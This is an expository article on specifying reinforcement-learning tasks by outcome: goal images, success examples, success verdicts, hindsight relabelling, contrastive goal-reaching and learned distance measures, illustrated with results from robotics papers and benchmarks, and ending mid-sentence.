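# Goal examples and success states as a specification of reward

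## Specifying a task by its outcome

In outcome specification, a person gives a learning machine a task by stating the desired result but not the behaviour that leads to it. The person might give a robot one or more photographs of a tidy table, or look at the table after each attempt and answer yes or no. The robot learns by trial and error how to produce the result. The approach belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, observes what happens and adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical score. Researchers use outcome specification to train robot arms, and to train language models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the final answer.

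A learning algorithm works with numbers, so someone has to express the desired outcome as a score. There are several methods for doing this, and it can go wrong in more than one way.

### Basic vocabulary

Suppose a robot arm must put a cup on a shelf. The *state*, written s, is everything about the world at one moment that affects what happens next, including the positions of the arm, the cup and the shelf. A robot that works from a camera has only an image, which is an *observation* of the state, though papers on image-based learning often call the image itself the state. An *action* is something the arm can do in one time step, such as moving the gripper two centimetres or opening it. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each action a probability in each state. An *episode* is one attempt, which starts with the cup on the table and ends when time runs out.

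At each step the agent (the program that chooses the actions) receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *return* adds up these rewards and gives later ones less weight:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. A *value function* gives the expected return from a state, or from an action in that state. Many algorithms learn an estimate of it during training.

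All of this takes the reward for granted. With a real cup and a real shelf, someone has to supply it.

### Hand-written rewards and demonstrations

The traditional method is to write a formula for the reward. For the cup, it might subtract the distances from gripper to cup and from cup to shelf, and add a bonus once the cup stands on the shelf. In a real example from *Recursive Classification* (Eysenbach, 2021), a simulated robot hand must pick up a hammer and drive a nail into a board. Earlier work on that task used a reward with separate terms for the distance from hand to hammer, the distance from hammer to nail, and whether the nail had gone in.

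A simulator can compute those distances exactly, but a camera cannot, so using the formula on a real robot requires another way to measure them. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang et al., 2019) lists what earlier robotics projects installed to get their rewards: thermal cameras to track fluids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to read the state of a door. Even these sensors are not enough for some tasks. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that distance can be computed from the positions of objects, but cleanliness requires other evidence. Most people can recognize a clean room, but often a person could not write down the formula with any amount of equipment. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) argues that users have only an implicit understanding of what they want.

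A formula can also reward the wrong thing. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) repeats the standard example of a vacuum cleaner that earns reward for picking up dirt and can therefore earn more by dumping the dirt out and picking it up again. Rewards for intermediate steps are especially prone to this problem. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them and still lose the game.

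Demonstrations avoid the need to write a reward formula. A person performs the task through the robot, either by pushing its arm around by hand or by steering it remotely, and the algorithm copies the behaviour (imitation learning) or infers a reward that would explain it (inverse reinforcement learning). Giving demonstrations is slow and unintuitive. Singh and colleagues' more basic objection is that showing the robot how to do the task defeats a central purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let the robot discover that for itself.

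Specifying a task by its outcome requires less of a person than demonstrating it. In Fu and colleagues' terms, the expert shows *what* result is desired and need not know *how* to reach it. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) describes a user who solves the task with two arms although the robot has one. Photographs of the solved task are still valid examples, but a recording of the two-armed movements would be of little use. The user could even find the photographs on the internet. According to Eysenbach, a clumsy user can also provide examples, as long as they can look back and pick out the few moments when the task was solved.

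Specifying the outcome also leaves the agent free to find a better way than the person would have shown. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence that this happens. In its experiments, simulated arms learned multi-step tasks, such as stacking blocks, from a reward for the result and a small set of demonstrations to get learning started. The trained policy often did better than the demonstrator. So demonstrations can give the agent a starting point while the outcome remains what it tries to maximise.

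### What the person supplies

Outcome specifications come in three forms: a goal state, a set of success examples, or a verdict on the final result.

A goal state is one particular arrangement of the world for the agent to reach. For the cup, the person might give its coordinates on the shelf, or put it there once and take a picture to use as a goal image. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020), which proposed tidying and arranging objects as a standard test for robots, distinguishes the set S* of acceptable end states from the specification g that the agent receives. The specification might be a list of object positions, an image, a sentence or a set of logical conditions. The photograph of the cup shows only one member of a very large S*, since the cup may stand to the left or the right and its handle may point anywhere.

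Success examples show many of the states that count as success. The person supplies observations in which the cup is on the shelf, ideally in different places and different light, with nothing about how it got there. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes such examples as easier to provide than demonstrations and more general than a single goal, because success can then be more abstract than reaching one state. The amount of work varies. For the hammer task, Eysenbach and colleagues supplied 200 examples of the finished result. Singh and colleagues trained a real robot arm on tasks that included putting books on a bookshelf. They began with photographs of the finished task, then during training had the user label 25 to 75 new images per run, each as a success or failure.

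A verdict judges the result of each attempt, so the person doesn't have to provide a picture in advance. The reward is 0 until the agent completes the task and 1 when it does. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) notes that recent progress in both language-model reasoning and robot control has relied on this kind of reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used a simple rule to check answers to mathematics problems, which required the model to give its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box. It checked programs by running them against test cases.

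Success is harder to judge in robotics. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 systems that score robot behaviour and sorts them by the source of the judgment: a person, a written rule, a trained model, or signals from inside the policy. A rule that reads the final positions of objects takes almost no computation and yields one bit per episode, but it needs exact positions, which in practice confines it to simulation. Across the survey, a high score gives less information about the task as judgments become easier to produce and more frequent.

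| Method | What the person supplies for the cup task | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | A formula, plus sensors for every quantity in it | Express success, and usually progress, in numbers |
| Demonstrations | Recordings of the arm moving the cup to the shelf | Perform the task through the robot |
| Goal state or image | One picture or set of coordinates | Produce or find one finished result |
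| Success examples | Many pictures of cups on the shelf | Recognise or arrange many finished results |
| Verdict | A yes or no after each attempt, or a check that gives one | Judge a result once it exists |

An agent has to find more by itself when the person supplies less. If the only feedback is whether the task succeeded, an untrained robot arm has nothing to learn from until it happens to put a cup on the shelf. Even then, the algorithm must work out which of several hundred movements led to the success. This is less of an obstacle for an agent that already succeeds occasionally. SimpleVLA-RL, a system in the survey by Wan and colleagues, started with a policy trained on a single demonstration per task and reached near-perfect performance in simulation with the success check as its only reward.

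### The success variable

The same notation covers all three forms. Let e equal 1 if the task is solved and 0 if it is not, and let p(e=1|s) be the probability that state s solves the task. This probability is close to 1 when the cup is upright on the shelf and close to 0 when it is on the table, and people might reasonably put it somewhere in between when the cup is half over the edge of the shelf. Specifying a goal state sets p(e=1|s) to 1 at that state and 0 elsewhere. Success examples are samples of states for which e = 1. A verdict gives the value of e for a result the agent has produced.

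The aim is then to make future success as likely as possible, and Eysenbach and colleagues show that this is ordinary reinforcement learning with p(e=1|s) as the reward. The argument is short. Imagine that at every step the episode stops with probability 1 − γ, and that someone inspects the shelf when it stops. The chance of stopping at step k is (1 − γ)γᵏ. The chance that the inspector finds the task solved is therefore

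P(success) = Σₖ (1 − γ)γᵏ E[p(e=1|sₖ)] = (1 − γ) E[Σₖ γᵏ p(e=1|sₖ)],

where E averages over the episodes that the policy produces. The last sum is the return from the previous formula, with p(e=1|s) in the place of the reward. The factor 1 − γ is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best.

The objective gives a higher score to a policy that succeeds earlier and to one whose success lasts longer. With γ = 0.99, a policy that gets the cup onto the shelf at step 50 and leaves it there scores 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, while one that takes until step 100 scores 0.37. If the cup goes up at step 50 but falls off at step 60, the score is only 0.06.

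Defining "success" differently changes the objective. In the setup of Tsao and colleagues, scoring stops at the first success and there is no discount, so the expected return equals the probability of succeeding. An attempt still receives the full return if the cup falls off ten steps later. In event-based control, the framework of Fu and colleagues, the person chooses whether the event should happen at least once, at every step or at a set time.

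p(e=1|s) is the probability that the task is solved in state s, which differs from the probability that it will be solved later. A cup in the gripper ten centimetres from the shelf does not solve the task, though the robot may well be about to solve it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, train a model to predict eventual success using only a success or failure label at the end of each attempt, then use the prediction as a reward at every step. They warn that a reward that is never negative may favour long attempts. An arm that hovers beside the shelf with a predicted success of 0.9 would receive 0.9 per step for as long as it hovered. They therefore subtract 1 from the prediction, so that the reward at each step is the negative of the predicted probability of failure.

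In practice, the algorithm does not receive p(e=1|s), so it must either estimate this function from whatever the person supplied or, as in the recursive classification method of Eysenbach and colleagues, learn to predict future success without estimating the function separately.

### Two kinds of error

A success detector is any learned model that makes this judgment. It can accept a failure as a success (a *false positive*) or reject a success (a *false negative*), perhaps because a jar blocks the camera's view of everything but the cup's handle.

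*Event2Reward* (2026) includes a recording of a real robot failing to put a red cup inside a cabinet. The robot lifts the cup from the table and carries it to the cabinet, but is still holding it outside when the recording ends. From a badly placed camera, this could look like success and cause a detector to report a false positive.

False positives do more harm than false negatives because training pushes the policy towards states that the detector scores highly. The policy therefore moves towards false positives and away from false negatives, which can slow learning or hide a good solution. For this reason, Singh and colleagues asked the user to label the images that the detector rated most likely to be successes, since only those could be false positives.

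### Three questions

Three questions can be put to any outcome specification, and they organise what follows.

An image of the desired outcome does not show which of its features matter. A photograph of the cup on the shelf also records the lighting, the position of the arm and the plates next to the cup, and the person cares about few of these. It can also leave out things the person does care about, such as objects that are out of view or that belong inside other objects, both of which Batra and colleagues mention. More examples help, but they also contain incidental patterns. Eysenbach and colleagues imagine a person who usually puts things away at eye level and a robot whose experience is mostly of the lowest shelf. Under a common assumption about how the examples arose, the robot would treat the higher shelf as more satisfactory, though the person had no such preference.

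A success detector that is accurate on a fixed set of recordings can still fail during training, because the policy's behaviour changes and so do the attempts the detector has to judge. In *CriticHack* (2026), training a robot policy to open a drawer using a learned model's scores as the reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. When the simulator's own completion signal supplied the reward, only the success rate rose. The *DeepSeek-R1* developers were concerned about such effects, so they kept learned reward models out of their reasoning training and used rules instead.

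Batra and colleagues state explicitly that their definition does not constrain the states between the start and the goal. This freedom lets an agent improve on its teacher, but it also allows bad routes. A robot arm placing a cup on a shelf might make room by sliding a glass aside or by knocking it to the floor. A check of only the cup's position gives both attempts a 1. A wider check could detect the broken glass because the pieces are still there at the end, but it would miss an arm that swung past someone's face on the way to the shelf, since that leaves no trace in the final state.

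## Learning to reach any given goal state

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one policy for many goals. The policy, written π(a|s,g), receives a goal g as well as the current state s. Given the coordinates of the upper shelf, it puts the cup there. Given those of the lower shelf, it puts the cup there instead, with no training in between. The usual reward is a threshold test on the state that follows each action:

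r(s,g) = 1 if s lies within a distance ε of g, and 0 otherwise.

The distance can be measured over only part of the state. In the robot-arm experiments in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), a goal specified only the three coordinates of one object, so the arm's posture did not affect the reward.

*Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to Leslie Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993). In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced universal value functions, which take the goal as an extra input. Q(s,a,g) is then the expected return from taking action a in state s when the goal is g. The training program draws a goal at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. One network learns the values for all goals, so learning to put the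 cup 10 cm from the edge of the shelf also helps with putting it 12 cm from the edge.

### Why the threshold reward is too sparse

Andrychowicz and colleagues show the difficulty with a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent has n steps to turn a random starting row into a random target row. A person would simply flip the bits that differ. The agent has to discover this from a reward of −1 at every step until the rows match and 0 when they do. (Adding 1 to each of these gives the 1-or-0 reward above, and in episodes of fixed length that doesn't change which policy is best.)

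A row of 40 bits has about 1.1 trillion possible states, and an episode visits at most 41 of them. An untrained agent therefore has at most a 1 in 27 billion chance of reaching the target in a given episode. Until it does, every action earns the same reward. Methods that push an agent to seek out unfamiliar states don't solve this, because there are far too many states to visit.

### Hindsight relabelling on one failed attempt

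Hindsight relabelling lets an agent learn from failed attempts. Suppose a robot arm must push a box to within 5 cm of the point (40, 10) on a table, with coordinates in centimetres. It makes four moves and leaves the box about 13 cm from the target.

| Move | Box position afterwards | Reward for the original goal (40, 10) | Reward for the substitute goal (32, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gripper reaches the box | (10, 10) | 0 | 0 |
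| 2. Push | (16, 12) | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Push | (24, 16) | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Push | (32, 20) | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm then does the following:

1. It stores each move in a memory called the replay buffer, as a record of the state, the action, the next state, the goal and the reward. All four rewards are 0.
2. It picks a position that the box did reach, here the final one, and makes that the substitute goal.
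3. It copies the four records, writes the substitute goal into each and recomputes the rewards. The last one becomes 1.
4. It trains on both sets of records.

Training moves each value Q(s,a,g) towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′,g), where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If the episode counts as finished on success and γ is 0.99, the fourth move gets a value of 1 for the goal (32, 20), the third 0.99, the second about 0.98 and the first about 0.97. The episode thus provides some evidence about how to get a box to (32, 20). After many episodes that end in different places, the network can estimate values for goals in between, including (40, 10).

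Rewriting the goal is valid because the goal affects which actions the arm chooses but not how the box responds to a push. The policy chose the recorded actions for a different goal, so the method needs an *off-policy* algorithm, one that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. It also needs a way to compute the reward for any goal, which the threshold test provides.

The final state is only one possible substitute goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues got their best results by drawing four or eight substitute goals for each move from later states in the same episode. With more than eight, performance fell because too few records in the buffer had the original goals. The substitute goals also get harder without anyone planning it. An untrained arm barely moves the box, so it first learns from nearby goals, then from more distant ones as it improves.

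### The bit-flipping and robot-arm experiments

On the bit-flipping problem, a standard algorithm called DQN succeeded with at most 13 bits, or up to 50 with hindsight relabelling. The limit of 13 seems to depend on the implementation. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) repeated the experiment and found that DQN learned nothing even with 8 bits, while DQN with relabelling did learn.

The robot experiments used a simulated seven-jointed arm and three tasks: pushing a box to a point on the table, hitting a puck so that it slid to a point out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. An attempt succeeded if the object ended within 7 cm of the goal, or 20 cm for sliding. Without relabelling, the learning algorithm solved none of the tasks, and adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states produced some progress only on sliding. With relabelling, and substitute goals drawn from later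 in the episode, the arm solved all three almost perfectly. Relabelling helped even when every episode had the same goal, but learning was faster when the goals varied, so it may be better to train on many goals even if only one matters.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried a reward based on the distance between the object and the goal. None of the versions they tried solved any of the tasks, with or without relabelling. They suggest that the distance reward failed because it differs from the success test they cared about, and because it penalises clumsy movements, so in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

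To get the lifting result, the experimenters recorded one state in which the gripper already held the box and started half the training episodes from it. When Nair and colleagues left this out, relabelling alone failed every time. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they could drop the recorded state if some of the goals lay on the table, where the arm could reach them by pushing. Relabelling therefore doesn't remove the exploration problem entirely, because an arm that never lifts a box produces no episodes from which to learn about goals in the air.

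The lifting policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials when transferred to a physical robot without further training. It had trained on exact positions from the simulator and could not handle small errors in the camera's estimate of the box's position. After retraining with about 1 cm of random error added to the observations, it succeeded in all 5 trials. Five trials is a very small test, but in 2017 it was notable that a policy trained only on success and failure worked on a real arm at all.

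### Removing the threshold

Someone still has to choose ε and a way to measure distance. For a box on a table this is easy. For camera images it is much harder, and learned distances between images are a subject of their own. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the choice by defining the reward as a probability:

r(s,a,g) = (1 − γ) P(next state = g | s, a).

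With continuous states the chance of hitting g exactly is zero, so P becomes a probability density, but the reasoning is the same. Multiplying the reward at each later step by the discount and adding up gives

Q(s,a,g) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ P(sₖ = g | s, a), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The right-hand side is the *discounted future-state distribution*. It measures how likely the agent is to stop in state g if it takes action a and then follows its policy, stopping with probability 1 − γ after every step as in the previous section. At γ = 0.99, it stops after 100 steps on average.

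The value of an action is therefore the probability that a certain future state is the goal, so any method that estimates this probability also estimates the value function, without having to compute a reward.

### Contrastive learning of future states

A probability distribution over images is very hard to learn directly. A classifier that distinguishes real futures from random ones is easier to train, and its output contains the same information.

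The training data are recordings of the agent's earlier attempts. From a random moment in a recording, the algorithm takes the state s and action a, then pairs them with two other states. The positive example is a state from later in the same recording, with the gap drawn from the random-stopping rule. The negative example is a future state that followed some other, randomly chosen moment. One network turns (s,a) into a list of numbers φ(s,a), and another turns the candidate state into a list ψ(g) of the same length. Their inner product is a score,

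f(s,a,g) = φ(s,a)ᵀψ(g),

and training adjusts both networks to maximise

log σ(f(s,a,g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s,a,g⁻))),

where g⁺ is the positive example, g⁻ is the negative one, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no classifier.

Let p(g|s,a) be the discounted future-state distribution and p(g) the frequency of g among the negative examples. Since there are as many positives as negatives, the best possible classifier says "real future" with probability p(g|s,a) / (p(g|s,a) + p(g)). Solving for the score gives

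f(s,a,g) = log [p(g|s,a) / p(g)].

Suppose a box is at the left edge of the table in 1% of all future states in the data, but in 5% of those that follow a push to the left and 0.2% of those that follow a push to the right. The classifier then outputs 0.83 for the left push and 0.17 for the right, and the scores are about 1.6 and −1.6. The unknown p(g) is the same for both pushes, so it doesn't affect which one scores higher. The policy learns to choose the action with the highest score for the goal it receives.

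The positive examples are a form of hindsight relabelling, because each treats a state that the agent happened to reach as a goal. Ordinary hindsight relabelling still needs a reward and learns by *bootstrapping*, which means training each value estimate on other estimates, while the contrastive version uses neither. *PRTS* (2026), a system built on contrastive goal-reaching, gives the absence of bootstrapping errors as the method's advantage.

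The classifier learns from where the agent went while pursuing many different goals, so it may underestimate how often the agent would reach g if it were trying to. Training therefore alternates between fitting the classifier, improving the policy and collecting new data. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this improves the policy, but their proof assumes a small, countable state space, a perfect classifier and an extra step that discards some of the data. They left that step out of their main experiments because it could hurt performance, so the proof does not quite cover the algorithm they ran.

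In those experiments, only the contrastive method learned to move an object from one bin to another. With camera images as input, it succeeded less than half the time, while the other goal-reaching methods made no progress.

### Luck, distance and unfamiliar goals

Much of the evidence on where these methods fail comes from *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for *offline* learning, in which the agent learns only from fixed recordings. It has 85 datasets, and each task has five test goals. The success rates below, in per cent, are from its launch and cover three of the six methods tested. The hierarchical method first picks an intermediate goal and then acts to reach it. The shortest-path method assumes that actions have predictable results and learns how many steps separate any two states.

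| Task | Contrastive | Hierarchical | Shortest-path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 95 | 96 | 88 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 16 | 65 | 14 |
| Humanoid robot, medium maze | 60 | 89 | 21 |
| Humanoid robot, giant maze | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Moving point, large maze | 39 | 58 | 86 |
| Moving point, maze of the same size with teleporters | 24 | 18 | 4 |

In the last two rows, a teleporter sends the agent to one of three exits at random, and one of them is a dead end. The shortest-path method falls from 86% to 4%.

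Relabelling can make such gambles look safe because it treats wherever the agent ended up as the goal. An episode in which the teleporter sends the agent to the dead end becomes a successful example of reaching the dead end. An algorithm trained only on relabelled episodes would therefore have no examples of the teleporter failing to lead to the goal. Mixing in goals from elsewhere in the data restores some of the failures, but many offline methods also give extra weight to outcomes that beat expectations, which favours good luck as well as good actions when outcomes are random. Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting false routes path mirages and treat them as a general hazard of learning from recordings with random outcomes. Their method looks for states after which the recordings diverge, then avoids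 a route if any branch leads to a state from which the agent cannot reach the goal. It outperformed earlier methods, especially on long tasks with random outcomes.

Distant goals are hard to learn to reach even when nothing is random. In the giant maze, the humanoid can need 3,000 steps to reach a goal. Bootstrapping estimates the value of such a distant goal from estimates for nearer goals, which in turn depend on other estimates. Jeon and Lee (2026) explain in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* that the update also takes the maximum over several noisy estimates, so it tends to select overestimates and pass their error on to the estimates that depend on them.

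A goal can also be unlike anything in the training data. OGBench tests one version of this by cutting the recordings into short trips of at most four maze cells, so that the agent has to join up to eight of them to reach a test goal. For the four-legged robot in the large maze, success falls from 83% to 11% with the contrastive method and from 91% to 67% with the hierarchical one. In the giant maze, the hierarchical method's success falls from 65% to 2%. Every place in these mazes appears somewhere in the recordings, and only the combination of start and goal is new. A user's photograph of a room the robot has never seen would presumably be harder. Bortkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark avoids this problem by drawing training goals from a known distribution.

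### Progress in 2025 and 2026

That benchmark, JaxGCRL, covers *online* learning, where the agent collects its own data. It runs the simulation and the learning on one graphics processor and is up to 22 times faster than the earlier contrastive code, completing 10 million steps in about ten minutes. Contrastive learning did best on most of its tasks. But on two tasks for a four-legged robot, pushing a ball to a target and crossing a big maze, it succeeded only about 40% of the time even after 300 million steps.

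Much larger gains came from deeper networks. Reinforcement learning has usually relied on networks of two to five layers, but Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*. They measured performance by the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near the goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
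|---|---|---|
| Arm pushing an object (easy) | 308 | 762 |
| Arm moving an object between bins | 38 | 219 |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The last row shows about a thousandfold improvement, but the humanoid still spends only 6% of its time near the goal. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With 4 layers the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked. With 256 it learned to vault over a wall that blocked its way in a maze, a behaviour nobody had asked for or ruled out. The gains may come partly from better value estimates. In one maze, the shallow network scored places by their straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring the walls, while the deep network's scores followed the corridors.

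Deeper networks also generalised better. After training only on goals up to 3 units from the start, a 4-layer agent could reach a test goal 4 units away but none of the farther ones. A 64-layer agent sometimes reached the farthest goal.

Deeper networks take longer to train. For the humanoid on open ground, training took 11 hours with 64 layers and an hour and a half with 4. Extra depth also did little for the standard algorithms that learn by bootstrapping, even with hindsight relabelling, and it made the contrastive method much worse in two of three offline tests on OGBench. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained deep and shallow networks on data that a shallow agent had collected, and both did badly. Part of a deep network's advantage is that it explores better, and an agent that learns from fixed recordings cannot explore.

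For offline learning, Jeon and Lee split each recorded route in half and keep halving the pieces down to single steps. The value function learns the single steps first, then progressively longer stretches. If the value of a goal is γ raised to the number of steps needed, the value of a whole route is the product of the values of its two halves. At γ = 0.99, for example, two 100-step stretches worth 0.37 each make a 200-step route worth 0.13. A route of 3,000 steps then depends on about 12 levels of estimates, where ordinary bootstrapping may need thousands. Since the recorded route may not be the shortest, the method adds a second training objective to find shortcuts that combine pieces of different recordings. On the five hardest long-distance tasks in OGBench, the method raised the best average score from 55 to 64. It assumes that actions have predictable results, so it does not address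 the problem of the teleporters.

In *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) distinguish three meanings of "reaching a goal": getting there and staying, being there at one exact time, and getting there at least once before a deadline. They prove that the best policy can differ between the three. For example, an agent that has to cross a river may be able to jump, which is quick but usually fails, or walk round by a bridge, and the better choice depends on which kind of success counts. Relabelling with the final state builds in a preference for being at the goal when the episode ends. The distinction matters most when actions have unpredictable results. If the results are predictable, staying at the goal and reaching it before a deadline both reduce to finding the shortest path.

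The same paper connects goal-reaching to *unsupervised skill learning*, in which an agent practises without goals. The agent receives a skill number z and learns to behave so that an observer could guess z from what happens. Afterwards, a user assigns a skill to each goal. Researchers had found that this often works, but it was unclear why skills that are easy to tell apart should help an agent reach goals.

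Modirshanechi and colleagues define goal sensitivity as the average amount by which an agent does better at a goal when told to pursue it than when told to pursue a random one. Suppose there are N possible states and each is equally likely to be the goal. An agent that ignores its instructions is at the goal 1/N of the time by chance. When the task is to stay at the goal or be there at an exact time, average performance equals goal sensitivity plus 1/N, so an agent can improve only by making its future depend more on the goal it receives. They also prove that goal sensitivity sets upper and lower limits on how distinguishable the agent's behaviour is, which is what skill learning maximises.

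The measure of distinguishability has to match the task. Skills that reach the same final state by different paths are perfectly distinguishable by their paths, but useless for choosing where the agent ends up. The proofs assume a finite number of states and goals that specify the entire state. If a goal concerns only the position of a cup, the skills need to differ in where they leave the cup, and differences in the arm's posture would not help.

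## Measuring how close an image is to the goal image

A threshold reward needs a distance between the current state and the goal. If both are camera images, the simplest distance is the sum of squared differences between corresponding pixels.

### Why pixel distance misleads

For example, a black-and-white image might have 10,000 pixels, with white objects on a black background. The robot arm covers 1,000 pixels and the cup covers 50. In the goal image, the cup stands on the shelf and the arm rests on the left. A moving object changes both the pixels it leaves and the pixels it enters.

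| Result of the attempt | Pixels that differ from the goal image | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cup on the shelf, arm on the right | 2,000 | −2,000 |
| Cup still on the table, arm on the left | 100 | −100 |

The robot scores far better by putting its arm in the right place and leaving the cup alone. The distance doesn't guide the cup towards the shelf either. Until the cup overlaps its place in the goal image, the same 100 pixels differ whether it is 5 cm away or 50 cm. (Whether the user also wanted the arm on the left is a separate question, which no distance can answer.)

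### Distance in a learned latent space

One remedy is to compress each image into a short list of numbers, its *latent*, and compare those. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, did this with a variational autoencoder. An encoder e turns the image into a latent, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from it. Training reduces the rebuilding error and keeps the latents close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. The data were unlabelled images from a robot moving at random, 10,000 of them for the simulated pushing task. The reward is then

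r(s,g) = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖,

which is 0 when the two latents match. The robot could also draw random latents and practise reaching them, so nobody had to photograph goals for training.

A real robot arm learned to push a puck this way from about 25,000 samples. Over 15 test attempts, the puck ended an average of 4.5 cm from its goal, compared with 14.9 cm for an agent that used pixel distance and hindsight relabelling. That agent also had to learn directly from pixels, so the gap isn't due to the reward alone. But when Nair and colleagues changed only the reward in a simulated pushing task, the agent learned faster with latent distance than with pixel distance.

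Compression can lose small objects. The decoder's error is also summed over pixels, so leaving out a 50-pixel cup adds much less error than misplacing the arm. A latent distance is not always better than a pixel distance. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018), a robot had to arrange a simulated rope of pearls to match a few pictures. The median error was 0.54 with pixel distance and 0.59 with distance between an autoencoder's latents. The simulated images were clean and had a fixed background, which suits pixel distance. Pixel distance had already done badly on real images with unfamiliar objects.

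### Counting the steps between states

Another remedy is to measure distance by the time it takes to get from one state to the other. Suppose the arm needs 10 steps to return to the left, while moving the cup from the table to the shelf takes 60. The solved attempt is then 10 steps from the goal image and the unsolved one is 60, so the solved attempt counts as closer, as the user wants.

Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trained a network d to predict this number. From each of the robot's own recent episodes, the algorithm picks a state sᵢ and a later state sⱼ, and reduces the error

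½ (d(sᵢ,sⱼ) − (j − i))².

The reward is −d(s,g), the negative of the distance from the current state s to the goal g. In the main experiment, a real robot hand with nine joints took 8 hours to learn from camera images how to turn a valve by 180 degrees. Ten times during training, the user looked at the final states of recent attempts and picked the one closest to the desired result as the next goal, so the user didn't have to supply a goal photograph.

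Like hindsight relabelling, this can make a risky route look safe, because the network is trained only on pairs of states that the robot visited in the same episode. Suppose one route to the goal takes two steps but ends in a trap half the time, and another takes three steps and always works. The learned distance for the first route is 2 however often it fails, so a policy that moves to wherever the distance is smallest would take it. Hartikainen and colleagues instead add up the distances over the whole episode, so an agent stuck in a trap far from the goal is penalised at every step.

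Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, compared step counts with similarity between latents. Their agent learned a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of the agent's actions, and practised inside it. They trained the step-count network on these imagined episodes, and on pairs of images from different episodes, labelled with the largest possible distance so that the network would not underestimate how far apart unrelated images are. The table gives percentage success rates in simulation.

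| Test goals | Latent similarity | Step count |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen objects | 6.0 | 37.5 |
| Two blocks and two bins | 45.8 | 69.4 |
| Poses of a four-legged robot | 56.1 | 31.4 |
| Poses of a two-legged walker | 73.1 | 36.7 |

Neither latent similarity nor a separately learned measure is best for every task. With latent similarity, the robot arm matched its own position to the goal image and tended to ignore the objects. When the goal is a body pose, only the robot matters in the picture, so overall similarity works well and no separate measure has to be learned.

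Two goals can also differ in what an agent must do to reach them. *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (Ghosh, Gupta and Levine, 2018) gives the example of neighbouring houses on different roads, which are close on the map but take different driving to reach. The method starts with a policy that can already reach many goals and measures how much its choice of actions changes when one goal replaces another. It then trains latents whose distances match those differences. The drawback is that the method requires training the policy first.

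### Closeness learned from human video

Step counts normally come from the robot's own experience, which is slow to collect. Videos of people doing household tasks are plentiful and also show states in order. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) trained VIP, an image encoder φ, on part of Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos. VIP can learn from these videos even though they don't record muscle movements or robot commands.

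Training takes a clip and treats its last frame as the goal g. Write D(o) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ for the distance from frame o to the goal. In the form given by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, a follow-up, training minimises

(1 − γ) E[D(o₁)] + log E[exp(1 + γD(o′) − D(o))],

where o₁ is the first frame of the clip, and o and o′ are two consecutive frames from it. The first term pulls the start of the clip towards the goal. The second penalises any frame whose distance is less than about one step more than that of the next frame. The two balance when D(o) equals 1 + γD(o′), which makes D a discounted count of the frames left. With γ = 0.99, a frame three steps from the end should be at distance 1 + 0.99 + 0.98, or about 2.97.

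VIP then rewards the gain in closeness between two frames:

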